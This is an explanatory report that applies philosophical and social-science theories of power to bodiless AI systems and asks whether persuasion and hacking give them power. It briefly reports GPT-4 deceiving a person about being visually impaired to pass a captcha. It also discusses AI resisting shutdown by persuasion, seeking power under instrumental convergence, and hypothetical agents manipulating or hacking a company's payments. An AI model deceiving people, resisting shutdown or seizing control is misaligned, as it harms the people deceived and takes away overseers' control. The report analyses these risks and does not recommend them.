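# Whether influence over people and computer systems gives AI systems without bodies power

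## Why a missing body is thought to mean missing power

The best-known AI systems have no body. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on computers in a data centre, takes in and produces text, speech or images, and has no arms, wheels or motors of its own. Computer scientists, philosophers and writers on AI risk disagree about whether such a system could have power in the ordinary sense, as an employer or a government does. Those who believe it could argue that it can influence people by communicating with them, and can operate other computers or break into them. Those who doubt it often start their argument from the system's lack of a body.

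### The everyday objection

Safahi (2026), a novelist who writes about a hostile AI system, says in *Please Don't Let the AI Read This* that sensible people keep asking him how a computer would kill anybody. They point out that it has no hands, it sits in a data centre, and if it misbehaves someone can walk over and pull the plug. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a visit to the British foreign ministry, where one of the officials' main questions was whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous.

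*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post, argues against the objection that AI systems without bodies lack power. It traces the objection to experience, since the computers people know are not dangerous and have no arms or legs to hurt anyone with. This is an opponent's account of what sceptics think, but it does explain why the objection comes so readily to people new to the subject.

The objection runs together two claims. One is that a program can do little, because doing things in the world takes hands. The other is that people can switch it off. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, lends some support to both. He told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that many things require presence in the physical world, and that stopping a system at one site is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." (Doing it worldwide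 he called almost impossible.)

Whether people can switch off an AI system is a separate question from whether it has power. A minister whom the head of government can dismiss tomorrow still has power today, so a perfect off switch would mean that any power an AI system has can be revoked, but wouldn't settle whether it has any. A program that nobody can reach to switch off, such as one on an abandoned satellite, may have no power at all. The two questions are still linked because people operate the switch, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects a system much more capable than humans to persuade them not to use it, according to Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say*.

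A similar argument, easily confused with this one, is about minds rather than power. Bangor University's *We need to stop pretending AI is intelligent* argues that real machine thought is probably impossible because AI has no body, and so no senses, nerves, pain or pleasure. Even if this is right, a system can influence people without understanding anything. Drivers sometimes follow a navigation app down the wrong road, though the app understands nothing about roads. Understanding might matter when deciding whether the power belongs to the app or to someone else, but the app affects where the driver goes in either case.

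### Three questions

Behind the objection lie three questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

1. Does influence over people and machines count as power?
2. If it does, is the AI system itself the holder of that power, meaning the party to whom the power belongs, or is the system a tool through which other people use theirs?
3. Could such influence be enough for lasting control, meaning power that its holder keeps even when the people subject to it try to end it?

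Whether influence counts as power depends partly on which theory of power one accepts, and the theories disagree about persuasion. In everyday usage, people call a newspaper owner or a trusted adviser powerful regardless of their physical strength.

It is harder to say who holds the power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), distinguish capability from power and expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, even with advanced AI. This is partly a forecast, and it depends on people choosing to keep control. A post published by Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, takes the stricter view that an entity can be dangerous, rather than merely cause damage, only if it can decide to pursue a goal. On this view, today's language models cannot, because they predict text statistically and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If that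 is correct, the damage still happens, but any power behind it must belong to someone else.

Someone can accept that influence is power but think a company holds all of it, or think that AI systems already hold some power but that it will never amount to lasting control. To succeed, the everyday objection that AI systems lack power because they lack bodies must refute a particular claim, whether that influence is power, that AI systems hold some of it, or that it could amount to lasting control.

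### What an AI system without a body is

In this report, an AI system without a body is one that moves no physical equipment of its own and acts only through text, speech, images, payments and commands to computers. A self-driving car therefore has a body, but a program that sends instructions over a network to somebody else's robot does not.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a future system that lacks a human body but can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. This comparison is the core of his reply to the objection. An accountant who works from home and never meets her clients, for example, can still move their money. The comparison is useful even if existing systems can't match a skilled remote worker, because it shows that a missing body alone rules out, at most, what a remote worker can't do.

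How much of that range a system covers depends on what its builders connect it to. A plain chatbot produces an answer and stops. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal with tools, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. It usually combines a language model, which is a program that generates text from text, with other software that treats some of the model's output as commands. If the model outputs an instruction to open a web page, the software opens the page and passes the contents back to the model, which generates the next command. This cycle repeats until the task ends or someone interrupts it. An agent asked to find a plumber might compare prices, email two firms and put an appointment in the calendar while the user is away. Without the email account, the same model could draft the emails but not send them.

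An AI system without a body still needs hardware. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* lists what AI depends on: electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains, many of them fragile. In most scenarios, cutting the power or the network stops the machine. The newsletter Understanding AI says that few if any robots have the dexterity to mend overhead power lines or replace failing servers, though a reader who quoted the passage expected this to change soon. AI systems therefore depend on people to keep their hardware running, and those people could stop.

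The strongest part of the everyday objection is that AI systems depend on people, but they could still have power over the people they depend on. Governments have power over people even though they too would stop working without electricity and staff. The *Live Science* article is sceptical of nearly every AI catastrophe story, but it names influence as the most likely way advanced AI could exert control, by misleading people and manipulating institutions.

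### How text reaches the physical world

Text has physical effects only when it reaches a person or a machine that can move things, which happens in three main ways.

The simplest way for an AI system without a body to affect the physical world is through a person who acts on its message, as when a chatbot writes a recipe and somebody cooks it. The effect can be large even when nobody intended it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a language model whose output brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The case is good evidence of physical consequences but weaker evidence of power, because neither the model nor anyone else seems to have been trying to draw a crowd.

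A better-known example does involve a goal. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 needed to get past a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, and it claimed to be visually impaired to get a person's help. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) finds this less sinister than it sounds, because the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight, and a model trained on that text would produce the excuse as a statistically likely reason. This explanation bears on whether the model was scheming, but not on whether a program's false statement can move a person to act, which is all the route requires.

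An AI system without a body could also pay people to do physical work. When a household orders groceries online, a warehouse worker packs them and a driver delivers them. An AI agent with access to a card and a shopping account could place the same order. Paying the price would be enough to get the work done, and the driver would have no reason to ask who placed the order. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* relies on this point in what has become the standard reply to the objection that an AI without a body lacks power. It argues that a superhuman system would need only an internet connection, and that if it were rich, it could pay or manipulate many people into unknowingly serving its ends.

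The remaining route is to send a command to a computer that runs equipment. A person can turn on a boiler at home from a phone, and factories, water plants and power grids also use computers to run machinery, on a larger scale. The sender may have the owner's permission or may have broken in. Robots would expand what such commands can do. RAND warns policymakers that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for AI-enabled adversaries, though it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

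On every route, someone else's hands or machinery must make the final movement, which leaves room for refusal. The reader can ignore the message, the bank can block the payment, and the plant's engineers can keep the controls off the internet. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* uses this to make a better objection than the one about arms and legs. The commenter argues that in any disaster story, the equipment at the end of the chain does the harm, such as drones or a laboratory that makes viruses. If people keep control of that equipment, the disaster cannot happen, however clever the program is. The commenter concedes that a critic could reply that AI will become too persuasive for people to keep control, but denies that this follows from intelligence alone.

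That makes the argument easier to test, because researchers can measure how persuasive AI systems are. People who take the physical obstacles seriously also see persuasion as important. In Scientific American, a RAND scientist who examined how AI might cause human extinction lists four things it would need. They include control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons, and the ability to persuade people. The scientist calls every such scenario immensely challenging to carry out.

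### Terms for influence and power

Writers on this subject use several everyday words in narrower senses. The examples below involve only people, to keep assumptions about AI out of the definitions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them | A doctor explains a test result and the patient changes his diet |
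| Manipulation | Influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons | A caller pretends to be a grandson in trouble and a pensioner sends money |
| Coercion | Getting someone to act by threatening them with harm | A blackmailer obtains money by threatening to publish private photographs |
| Offensive cyber capability | The ability to enter, control or damage computer systems without permission | A criminal group can lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom |
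| Power to | The ability to bring about outcomes | A locksmith can open a jammed door |
| Power over | A relation in which one party can get another to think or do what it otherwise would not | A manager can get an employee to work on a Sunday |

Persuasion in this wide sense overlaps with manipulation. It includes honest argument, but also the phone call from someone pretending to be a grandson, which is manipulation too. A researcher who finds that a conversation changed people's minds has therefore found persuasion, but needs further evidence to say whether good reasons or tricks changed their minds.

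Coercion does not always require a body. The blackmailer in the table threatens to release information, which takes only a computer. Coercion can seem at first to be the one form of influence that needs a body, because a threat is usually a threat to do something.

Offensive cyber capability is first a power to act. It becomes power over people when they depend on the systems under attack and the attacker can set terms. A cyberattack can also have physical consequences without physical contact. In 2017 the malicious program WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to the *Live Science* article.

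### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophers and political theorists can say what would have to be true for influence to count as power and for a machine to hold it. They can also expose hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that all power ultimately rests on force. They cannot find out by reasoning alone how many people a chatbot would convince.

Researchers can test an AI system's influence on people by randomly assigning some of them to talk with it and others not to, then attributing differences in their later answers to the conversation. But people have little at stake when they answer a questionnaire, and the researchers chose both the topic and the audience. Tests of hacking are limited in a similar way, because they measure what a system achieves on a network that its testers built, which may lack the defenders and accidents of a real one.

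Incidents and everyday use involve real stakes and real victims, but researchers do not control the conditions. The public learns of only some cases, often from the company whose system was involved, and it can be hard to tell how much of an outcome came from the AI system and how much from the people who gave it a task.

Many people in history have ruled, or at least got their way, without physical strength, so power does not always require it. This lesson is harder to apply to software, because even a frail royal adviser had a body, a legal identity and usually some friends.

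There is no direct evidence about lasting control, because no AI system has ever held it. The only support comes from arguments about the future, which combine the other evidence with assumptions about abilities that systems do not yet have. A reader can check whether the steps follow and how much of the conclusion was already assumed.

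## Definitions of power that persuasion and hacking can satisfy

Six definitions of power from philosophy, sociology, political science and psychology are especially useful for deciding whether influence over people and machines counts as power. All six predate today's chatbots, so nobody worded them to include or exclude AI systems.

Two invented cases make the definitions easier to compare. In one, an AI agent with access to a company's email persuades an accounts clerk by email to approve a payment she would otherwise have held back. In the other, the same agent breaks into the company's payment software and sends the money itself, without the clerk's knowledge.

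### Power as a means or an ability

The oldest definition comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who defines a man's power in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651) as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". An apparent good is anything that seems good to the person who wants it, whether or not it turns out well. Hobbes sorts these means into two kinds. Natural powers are outstanding faculties of body or mind, such as extraordinary strength, prudence and eloquence. Instrumental powers are things people acquire and use to acquire more, such as riches, reputation and friends.

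For Hobbes, the body is only one of many sources of power. He counts having servants or friends as power, because their strength adds to one's own. A reputation for power is also power, because people who need protection gather around whoever has it. Eloquence is power because an eloquent person seems prudent, and people are more willing to let a prudent person govern them. The persuaded clerk closely fits his view of eloquence if she approves the payment because the agent's message seems to come from someone who understands the accounts.

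Control of a company's payment software would be an instrumental power because, like wealth, it is a means of getting other things. But Hobbes says that rich people who are not generous win no friends or servants, and that their wealth only exposes them to envy. An intruder with access to a company's money but no allies would be in a similar position, because nobody would defend that access once the company noticed it.

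The hardest part of this definition to satisfy is the apparent good, because a means is power only for someone to whom some future thing seems good. An agent told to get an invoice paid has a goal in a thin sense, since it keeps choosing steps that lead towards payment. But people who think wanting something requires feelings or consciousness will reply that nothing seems good to the agent.

A broader view treats power as ability, regardless of what the agent wants. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in his essay on AI and power, *Automatic Authorities* (2024), cites the political theorist Peter Morriss for the idea that "power to" describes what someone is able to do. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, cites Morriss for a slightly narrower version, in which people have power to the extent that they can take a broad range of actions.

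Both cases pass the ability test, provided the agent could do the same thing again and didn't just get lucky. On the narrower version, the hacked software is the better example, because one clerk's approval moves one payment, whereas an agent that controls the software can pay anybody. But ability is such a broad idea that passing the test proves rather little, since few people would call a pocket calculator powerful because it can multiply.

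### Power as getting one's way

In *The Forms of Power*, a chapter of his book *Power*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) defines power as "the production of intended effects". He distinguishes power over human beings from power over "dead matter". He lists three ways to influence a person: direct physical power over the person's body, as when a state imprisons or kills someone; rewards and punishments, as when an employer gives or withholds a job; and influence on opinion, which he calls propaganda in the broadest sense.

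The only body Russell's list mentions is that of the person being influenced. The person who gives orders at a prison need not be strong, and an employer or propagandist may never meet the people affected. In Russell's terms, the agent has influenced the clerk's opinion. Breaking into the payment software looks more like power over matter, at least until the missing money harms someone.

Russell's definition excludes accidental effects because it requires intention. For example, the crowd that a language model's output drew to an imaginary Halloween parade was not a sign of power on this definition, because nobody seems to have intended it. Anyone who holds that language models have no intentions also can't use the definition to attribute power to the models themselves. They could still say that power was exercised when the agent persuaded the clerk, if a human had set the agent to get the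 payment through, because the intended effect would be that human's.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defines power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance" and "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Of the six definitions, this one comes closest to explicitly ruling out a bodily requirement.

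Persuasion can overcome resistance if a clerk objects at first and the agent's arguments change her mind, though this is less obvious because she no longer resists once convinced. Weber's definition also concerns whether someone is in a position to prevail, and some translators write "even against resistance". Under that wording, power requires the ability to overcome resistance, but resistance need not be present every time. An agent that can regularly turn a firm no into a yes would meet this requirement, while one that can only win over clerks who had no objection would not.

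Hacking the payment software meets the resistance condition, because the money goes out even if the clerk objects. The social relationship condition is harder to meet. Software is not an actor, so the relationship has to be with the clerk or the company, and neither may know that the intruder exists. Whether that counts as a social relationship is debatable, as it is for a burglar and a sleeping householder.

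### Power as a relation between people

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He reaches this definition by imagining that he stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right side of the road. They all do, but people would think him mad if he claimed to have power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he directs them to turn at a junction where most would have gone straight ahead.

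Dahl further requires that A's action come before B's response and that there be some connection between the two parties, which he sums up as "no action at a distance". He leaves "connection" undefined, but one of his main examples is a president who makes a television appeal for higher taxes, so A doesn't seem to need to be physically present. An email can therefore connect an AI agent to a clerk, just as the broadcast connects the president to the Senate.

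Dahl also separates the base of power, the resources A can exploit, from the means by which A exploits them. A president's bases include jobs to hand out, the veto and personal charm, and the means include promising a job or threatening a veto. The agent's base might be its detailed knowledge of past invoices and the clerk's trust, and its means would be the message.

Read literally, one restriction in Dahl's paper does exclude AI systems, whether or not they have bodies. He proposes to treat power as a relation among people, and the actors he allows are individuals, groups, offices, governments and other human aggregates. He admits that ordinary speech also applies the word to relations with animals and objects, but he limits it to people because their relations give him enough to study. He does not argue that only human beings could have power.

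Two years later, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven defined power in a chapter of *Studies in Social Power* (1959), edited by Cartwright. They defined it as the potential to influence a person, where "influence" means a change that one party actually produces in that person. They measured a party's power in a given area of a person's opinions or behaviour by the greatest influence it could have there. A party may therefore have great power over what someone does and very little over what they believe.

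In a footnote, French and Raven restrict power to more or less enduring relations. They exclude influence so momentary that nobody could have predicted it from the existing relationship, because the concept of power would not help describe a social structure if every passing stimulus counted. So the agent influences the clerk if it fools her once with a clever email, but it has power over her only if the relationship lasts, for example if she has worked with it for months and usually does what it recommends.

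The two psychologists then name five bases of power.

| Base | What gives one party power over another | How an AI agent might have it over the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | She thinks the other party can reward her | It helps decide who gets a bonus |
| Coercive | She thinks the other party can punish her | It can report her to her manager |
| Legitimate | She accepts that the other party has a right to direct her | Management has told staff to follow its instructions |
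| Referent | She identifies with the other party | She has come to feel close to it |
| Expert | She thinks the other party has special knowledge | Its advice on invoices has usually been right |

Most of the bases depend on what the clerk thinks. Expert power, for example, requires her to believe that the agent knows more than she does, so convincingly faked knowledge would be enough. None of the five bases requires the agent to have a body. French and Raven do mention, however, that some cultures accept physical characteristics, along with age, intelligence and caste, as giving a person the right to direct others.

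Controlling the payment software does not in itself influence a person, so French and Raven's definition does not cover it. But it could supply two of their bases of power, reward and coercion. An agent that runs the payroll can pay the clerk early or not at all, and once she knows this, it has both kinds of power over her.

Such power may also end when its holder leaves. French and Raven describe a supervisor who orders employees to raise production from 100 pieces a day to 115. When the supervisor goes away for a week, one employee's output immediately falls back to 100 and another's only to 110. The fall, 15 pieces or 5, measures how far the new behaviour depends on the supervisor. French and Raven expect changes that rest on coercion to remain dependent on the supervisor, and to be stronger the more easily the supervisor can observe them. Payment software records every transaction, so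 whoever controls it can see at once whether the clerk has complied.

None of the six definitions makes having a body a condition of power. Each has some other condition that an AI system might not meet: something must seem good to it, or it must have intentions or a will, be human, or stand in a lasting relation to somebody. Someone who denies that a chatbot has power would have a stronger argument from one of these conditions, or from a narrower account of power such as Hannah Arendt's or Rainer Forst's, than from its lack of a body.

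### Putting a number on power over one person

Dahl's definition is a matter of degree, and he turns it into a measure. Let p1 be the probability that B does something if A intervenes, and p2 the probability that B does it if A does not. The amount of A's power, which Dahl calls M after *Macht*, the German word for power, is the difference:

M = p1 − p2

In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he does not, so M, the difference, is 0.3. In another, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from his teacher does not change that chance, M is 0, and asking politely gives the teacher no power over whether Jones reads the book. If a threat to fail him raises the chance to 99%, M is 0.98.

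Suppose the accounts clerk approves 5% of doubtful payments when left alone, and 65% when the agent argues for them. The agent's power over her, for this kind of decision and by this means, is 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. If she approved 95% when left alone and 97% after hearing from the agent, its power would be only 0.02. A high rate of agreement with an AI system is poor evidence of its power, because the people who agree might have done the same thing anyway.

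Measuring p2 is the hard part, because nobody can watch the same clerk make the same decision both with and without the agent. Randomised experiments on persuasion estimate p2 from a comparison group.

Dahl's measure of power, M, can be negative. He imagines that asking his son to stay home and mow the lawn always makes the boy go swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed home. An AI agent would likewise have negative power over a clerk who distrusts AI and blocks whatever it recommends. Dahl points out that M does not depend on what the actor intends, so an AI system could have power by this measure if it influenced people without intending anything. Russell's definition would not count that as power.

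One could do the same calculation for the hacked software. If it normally sends 5% of doubtful payments and sends all of them after the break-in, the difference is 0.95, compared with 0.60 for persuasion. But M would then describe power over a program, and Dahl meant it to describe power over people.

### How small effects add up

An influence that is tiny for each person can be large for a group. Lazar describes an evenly divided country before a first-past-the-post election, where someone can shift each voter's choice by a fraction of a per cent. That person has very little power over any one voter, but may have a great deal over the voters together.

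Suppose one million voters are evenly split between candidates X and Y, and an AI system persuades 5,000 of X's supporters, or 0.5% of all voters, to switch to Y. Y then wins by 505,000 votes to 495,000. The margin of 10,000 is twice the number of people who switched because each of them takes a vote from X and gives it to Y. If the system had instead persuaded those 5,000 people to stay at home, the margin would have been 5,000.

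The chance that a randomly chosen voter votes for Y has risen from 50% to 50.5%. Dahl's measure of power, M, is therefore 0.005. That is less than a hundredth of the agent's power over the clerk, but the shift in votes still decides the election.

This works only if the switches run in one direction, since 5,000 people switching each way would cancel out, and if no rival is doing the same for the other side. Most importantly, the contest has to be close. If X had started with 600,000 votes to Y's 400,000, the same 5,000 switches would have left X ahead by 190,000, and changing the result would have required more than 100,000 switches.

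Such comparisons can't always be reduced to a single number. Dahl asks whether he, who can get each of ten students to come in for an examination on a Friday afternoon, has more power than the New Haven police, who can stop about half the students parking near his office from overstaying the limit. He thinks nobody can answer this without being ready to treat the two relationships as comparable, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. Russell had noted a similar problem with two artists who both want to paint well and get rich. If one only paints well and the other only gets rich, nobody can say which has more power.

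Lazar also uses three separate measures of power: how large and robust the effects on a person are, how much of the person's life they cover, and how many people are subject to the same party. A chatbot that slightly changes what millions of people think about one election would score low on the first two and high on the third. An employer's scheduling software that decides one worker's hours every week would score higher on the effects and much lower on the number of people.

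### From control of a machine to power over a person

Dahl's definition fits the persuaded clerk better than the hacked software because it requires a person whose behavior changes. Lazar starts from the same idea but explains more fully how one person can get power over another. Alice can affect Bob's interests (what makes his life go better or worse), alter his options, or influence his beliefs and desires.

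In Lazar's example, Alice wants the secrets of Bob's firm, which competes with her own. If she breaks Bob's arm, she affects his interests directly. If she threatens to have it broken, she changes his options, because he can no longer keep quiet without getting hurt. She could also influence his beliefs and desires by showing him evidence that disclosing the secrets would benefit society. Finally, she could hack his computer so that it automatically uploads his emails to a server where she can read them.

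Lazar classes both the hack and the threat as changes to Bob's options. Before the hack, Bob could email a colleague about a new product and keep it secret from Alice's firm. Afterwards, he can still send the email, but he can't keep the secret if he does. The hack changes his options even though, unlike a threat, it depends on his not noticing the change. Alice has interfered only with a computer, but she has power over Bob because he relied on that computer to do something he wanted to do.

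The same reasoning applies to the payment software. The clerk's job gives her the option of holding a payment back. Once the agent controls the software, the money goes out even if she clicks "hold". Her behaviour has not changed, so the case barely counts as power under Dahl's test, but she has lost that option. The company has also lost money, which affects its interests.

How much power hacking a machine gives depends on how much people rely on that machine. If a hacker uses a clerk's computer to order a bank transfer, but the clerk can call the bank and stop it, she still has a way to refuse. Someone who breaks into an old server that nobody uses controls the server but doesn't gain power over anyone.

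People can also exercise this sort of power without breaking into a system. Lazar uses Roger Brownsword's phrase "technological management" for making unwanted behaviour technically impossible instead of punishing it. His examples include software that enforces copyright by restricting what buyers can do with digital content, and the four-foot boundary that Meta put around each user's figure in its virtual world so that nobody could invade another's personal space. Software can also create options, as when a social network suggests people to befriend.

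Russell's list does not clearly cover the agent that disables the hold button, because the agent does not touch the clerk's body, offer her a reward, threaten her with punishment, or change her mind. Russell was writing in 1938, when fewer everyday choices depended on machines that someone else could reprogram.

People's interests can also suffer without physical contact. Lazar mentions automated systems that help officials and firms decide on loans, visas, housing and pretrial detention. A person who stays in jail because of a risk score suffers one of the most serious effects a state can impose. Lazar attributes the power in these cases to whoever uses the system to make the decision, but he does not think this will be true of every AI system.

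### Power as whatever helps with many goals

People who write about AI risk often use "power" to mean something closer to useful resources than to command over others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2021 report that Bales quotes, uses the word for anything that tends to be useful to many different agents, whatever their goals. Money qualifies because it helps both someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to buy a yacht. Bales adds technologies with many uses, such as computing and energy generation. Hobbes similarly described riches, reputation and friends as means to acquire more power.

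On this definition, an agent that talks a clerk into paying one particular invoice gains little power, because it has achieved one objective without getting much that would help with others. An agent that can talk most clerks into most things, or that keeps control of the payment software, has something that would help with a great many objectives.

Carlsmith's sense of "power" supports a well-known argument. If power helps with almost any goal, then a system that pursues goals has a reason to acquire power, whatever its goals are. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Bales reads it as a claim about "power to", since it concerns what a system can achieve and not whom it can command.

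He warns against confusing the two senses. When one party has illegitimate power over another, the other always has less power as a result. But one party can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients who recover may be able to do more too. So even if AI systems gain power in Carlsmith's sense, people will not necessarily lose any.

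That conclusion requires further steps, and Bales suggests some. Directing people's work would help an AI system achieve many goals, so power over people can itself be a form of "power to". The system might also want power over people to stop them from shutting it down. Some resources are limited, so one party may get them only by depriving another. Each step adds an assumption about what the system wants and what it can do. Bales points out, for example, that a system might do better by trading with people than by forcing them.

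### Measuring influence in bits

In 2005 the computer scientist Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a formal measure of what an agent can do, which they called empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it later observes. An agent with no influence ends up in the same circumstances whatever it does, so those circumstances carry no information about its choices. Empowerment is high when an agent can bring about many different situations, each of which reliably reflects what it did.

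Empowerment is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A working light switch gives its user one bit of empowerment over the lamp, because anyone who looks at the lamp can tell which way the user set the switch.

People are less reliable than switches. Suppose that the clerk must either pay an invoice today or hold it until next month. The agent asks her for one or the other, and can see afterwards what she did. She complies 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time, whichever she was asked for. Her response now carries some information about the request, but less than a full bit, because the agent's request sometimes gets lost. For a case like this, where the chance of compliance p is the same for both requests, information theory gives

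empowerment = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) measures how uncertain the response is to someone who knows the request. At p = 0.9, H is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469, and subtracting it from 1 bit leaves about 0.53 bits. At p = 0.6, H is 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971, which leaves about 0.03 bits.

The table shows these figures alongside Dahl's measure, with only the definition of p2 changed. Normally p2 is the chance that B acts when A does nothing, but here it is the chance that the clerk takes the action when the agent has asked for the opposite.

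| Chance that the clerk complies | Dahl's difference | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0% | −1.0 | 1 |

Both measures are zero when a clerk complies half the time, because her choice then doesn't depend on what the agent asks. They differ more when influence is weak. If compliance drops from 90% to 60%, Dahl's difference falls to a quarter of its value, and empowerment falls to about an eighteenth. A clerk who always does the opposite of what she is asked gives the agent the worst possible score on Dahl's measure but a full bit of empowerment, because an agent that knows her habits can ask for the reverse of what it wants.

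Bits from separate people add up if the people respond independently and the agent can make a separate request to each. Ten such people who each comply 90% of the time give the agent about 5.3 bits. If nine of the ten copied the first, the total would stay at 0.53 bits. If the agent could only broadcast one of two messages to everybody, it could never get more than one bit, however many people obeyed, because it would have only two options. In this respect, a chatbot that holds a different conversation with every user has an advantage over a television station.

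Unlike Dahl's definition, empowerment also applies to control over machines. An agent that fully controls the payment software and can send a payment to any one of 1,024 accounts has 10 bits of empowerment, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one account. That is nearly twice what it would get from ten fairly obedient people.

The comparison is precise, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake. The agent would have the same 10 bits whether each payment were for a penny or a million pounds. Someone who could decide which of two candidates became president would have one bit of control over the result, the same as someone with a light switch. The measure also doesn't distinguish a clerk who complies because of good reasons from one who complies because of a lie or a threat. It counts only effects that the agent can observe, so an attack that blacked out a city would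 add nothing to the score if the agent lost its connection at the same moment.

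## Accounts of power that exclude persuasion, hacking or a lone holder

Some theorists define power more narrowly than Hobbes, Weber or Dahl did. Under these narrower definitions, an AI agent could break into a company's payment software, or persuade its accounts clerk with good arguments, and still have no power over anyone.

### Forst: power works through reasons

In *Noumenal Power* (2015), the German political philosopher Rainer Forst defines power as one party's capacity to motivate another to think or do something they would not otherwise have thought or done. This is close to Dahl's definition, but Forst adds that the first party motivates the second by changing the reasons on which the second acts. He calls such power "noumenal", from the Greek word for mind, because it exists in the thoughts of the people subject to it.

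He uses "reason" to mean whatever a person takes to justify what she does, even if it is a terrible one. A well-founded recommendation, a lie, a seduction, an order and a threat all give someone a reason. For example, a robber who points a gun at someone gives that person a reason to hand over their wallet.

Physical force alone gives nobody a reason. If a guard handcuffs a prisoner and carries him away, the prisoner does nothing and is moved as a stone might be. Forst makes the same point about a tank in a revolution. People may welcome it as a liberator, fear it, or see it as an enemy they no longer fear. In the last case it can still crush them, but it has lost its power over them because it no longer guides what they think. A kidnapper also loses power once the family stops taking his threat seriously. He can still kill the hostage, but Forst regards the killing as a sign that his power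 has gone.

This makes persuasion a central case of power. When the AI agent persuades the accounts clerk by email to approve a payment, it changes her reasons and therefore what she does. In Forst's view, even money and weapons, often seen as harder kinds of power, depend on reasons. Money moves only people whose aims require it, and weapons work only if people see them as a reason to obey.

The agent that breaks into the payment software and sends the money itself has no power in this sense, however much it takes, because power requires a person to respond and the clerk has done nothing. Suppose the agent instead locks the software and demands a fee for unlocking it. If the finance director pays because she believes she will otherwise lose a month's accounts, the agent has power over her. It has no power over her if she restores a backup and deletes the message, even though it disabled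 the software.

Forst's definition excludes only break-ins that bypass people altogether, so some break-ins count as power from the start. Suppose the software normally flags doubtful invoices, and the agent removes a flag before the clerk sees it. She then approves the invoice for reasons that seem good to her. Forst counts withholding important information as power when the aim is to steer someone in a particular direction, so the agent has exercised power over the clerk even though it never wrote to her.

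Forst also requires the effect to match what the first party intended. If a chatbot's cheerful tone happened to make its users save less for retirement, he would call that influence rather than power. Under his definition, as under Russell's, an AI system that has no intentions therefore cannot have power.

### Whether Forst leaves out too much

In 2018 the *Journal of Political Power* devoted an issue to the theory. In their editorial, *Special issue on noumenal power*, Haugaard and Kettner (2018) identify two worries that recur in the critics' articles. One is that the definition is too narrow, and the other is that reasons may not be the foundation of power.

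The philosopher Pablo Gilabert presses the first worry in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*. People ordinarily say that a dictator who can lock up dissidents has power over them, whether or not the arrests change anybody's mind. Dictators buy rifles and build cells to frighten people, but sometimes they simply want to get rid of dissidents. Gilabert also argues that Forst's own examples need physical power in the background, because a threat to kill works only on someone who believes the other person can carry it out. But this shows only that the victim must believe in the physical power, not that the power must exist, since a good bluff frightens people as well as a loaded gun does.

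Gilabert's own definition is much wider. An agent has power over a subject, which may be a person or a thing, to the extent that it can voluntarily determine whether that subject exists or behaves in a way that produces some outcome. Payment software is a thing, so an intruder that can make it send or withhold money has power over it, without anyone having to respond. Persuasion also counts, whether by argument or trickery. But like Forst, Gilabert attributes power only to holders that act intentionally.

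Forst (2018), in *Noumenal power revisited*, replies that this is a different subject. He wants to explain *Macht*, the power some people have over what others think and do. German has separate words for the strength needed to cut down a tree (*Kraft*) and for physical violence (*Gewalt*). He does not object to English speakers using "power" for all three, as in "horsepower". He still counts most violence as part of the exercise of power, because it is meant to affect the thinking of its victims or of people who witness it. He excludes only the isolated act that destroys or incapacitates a person and has no such effect.

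After that concession, much of the disagreement is about words. Both philosophers can accept that an intruder controls the payment software, and that this differs from getting a clerk to do something. Gilabert wants one word for both because he thinks people who care about justice should worry about anyone able to kill or imprison others, whether or not that ability changes how anyone thinks. Someone worried about AI systems that can shut down a hospital's computers has the same reason to prefer his definition.

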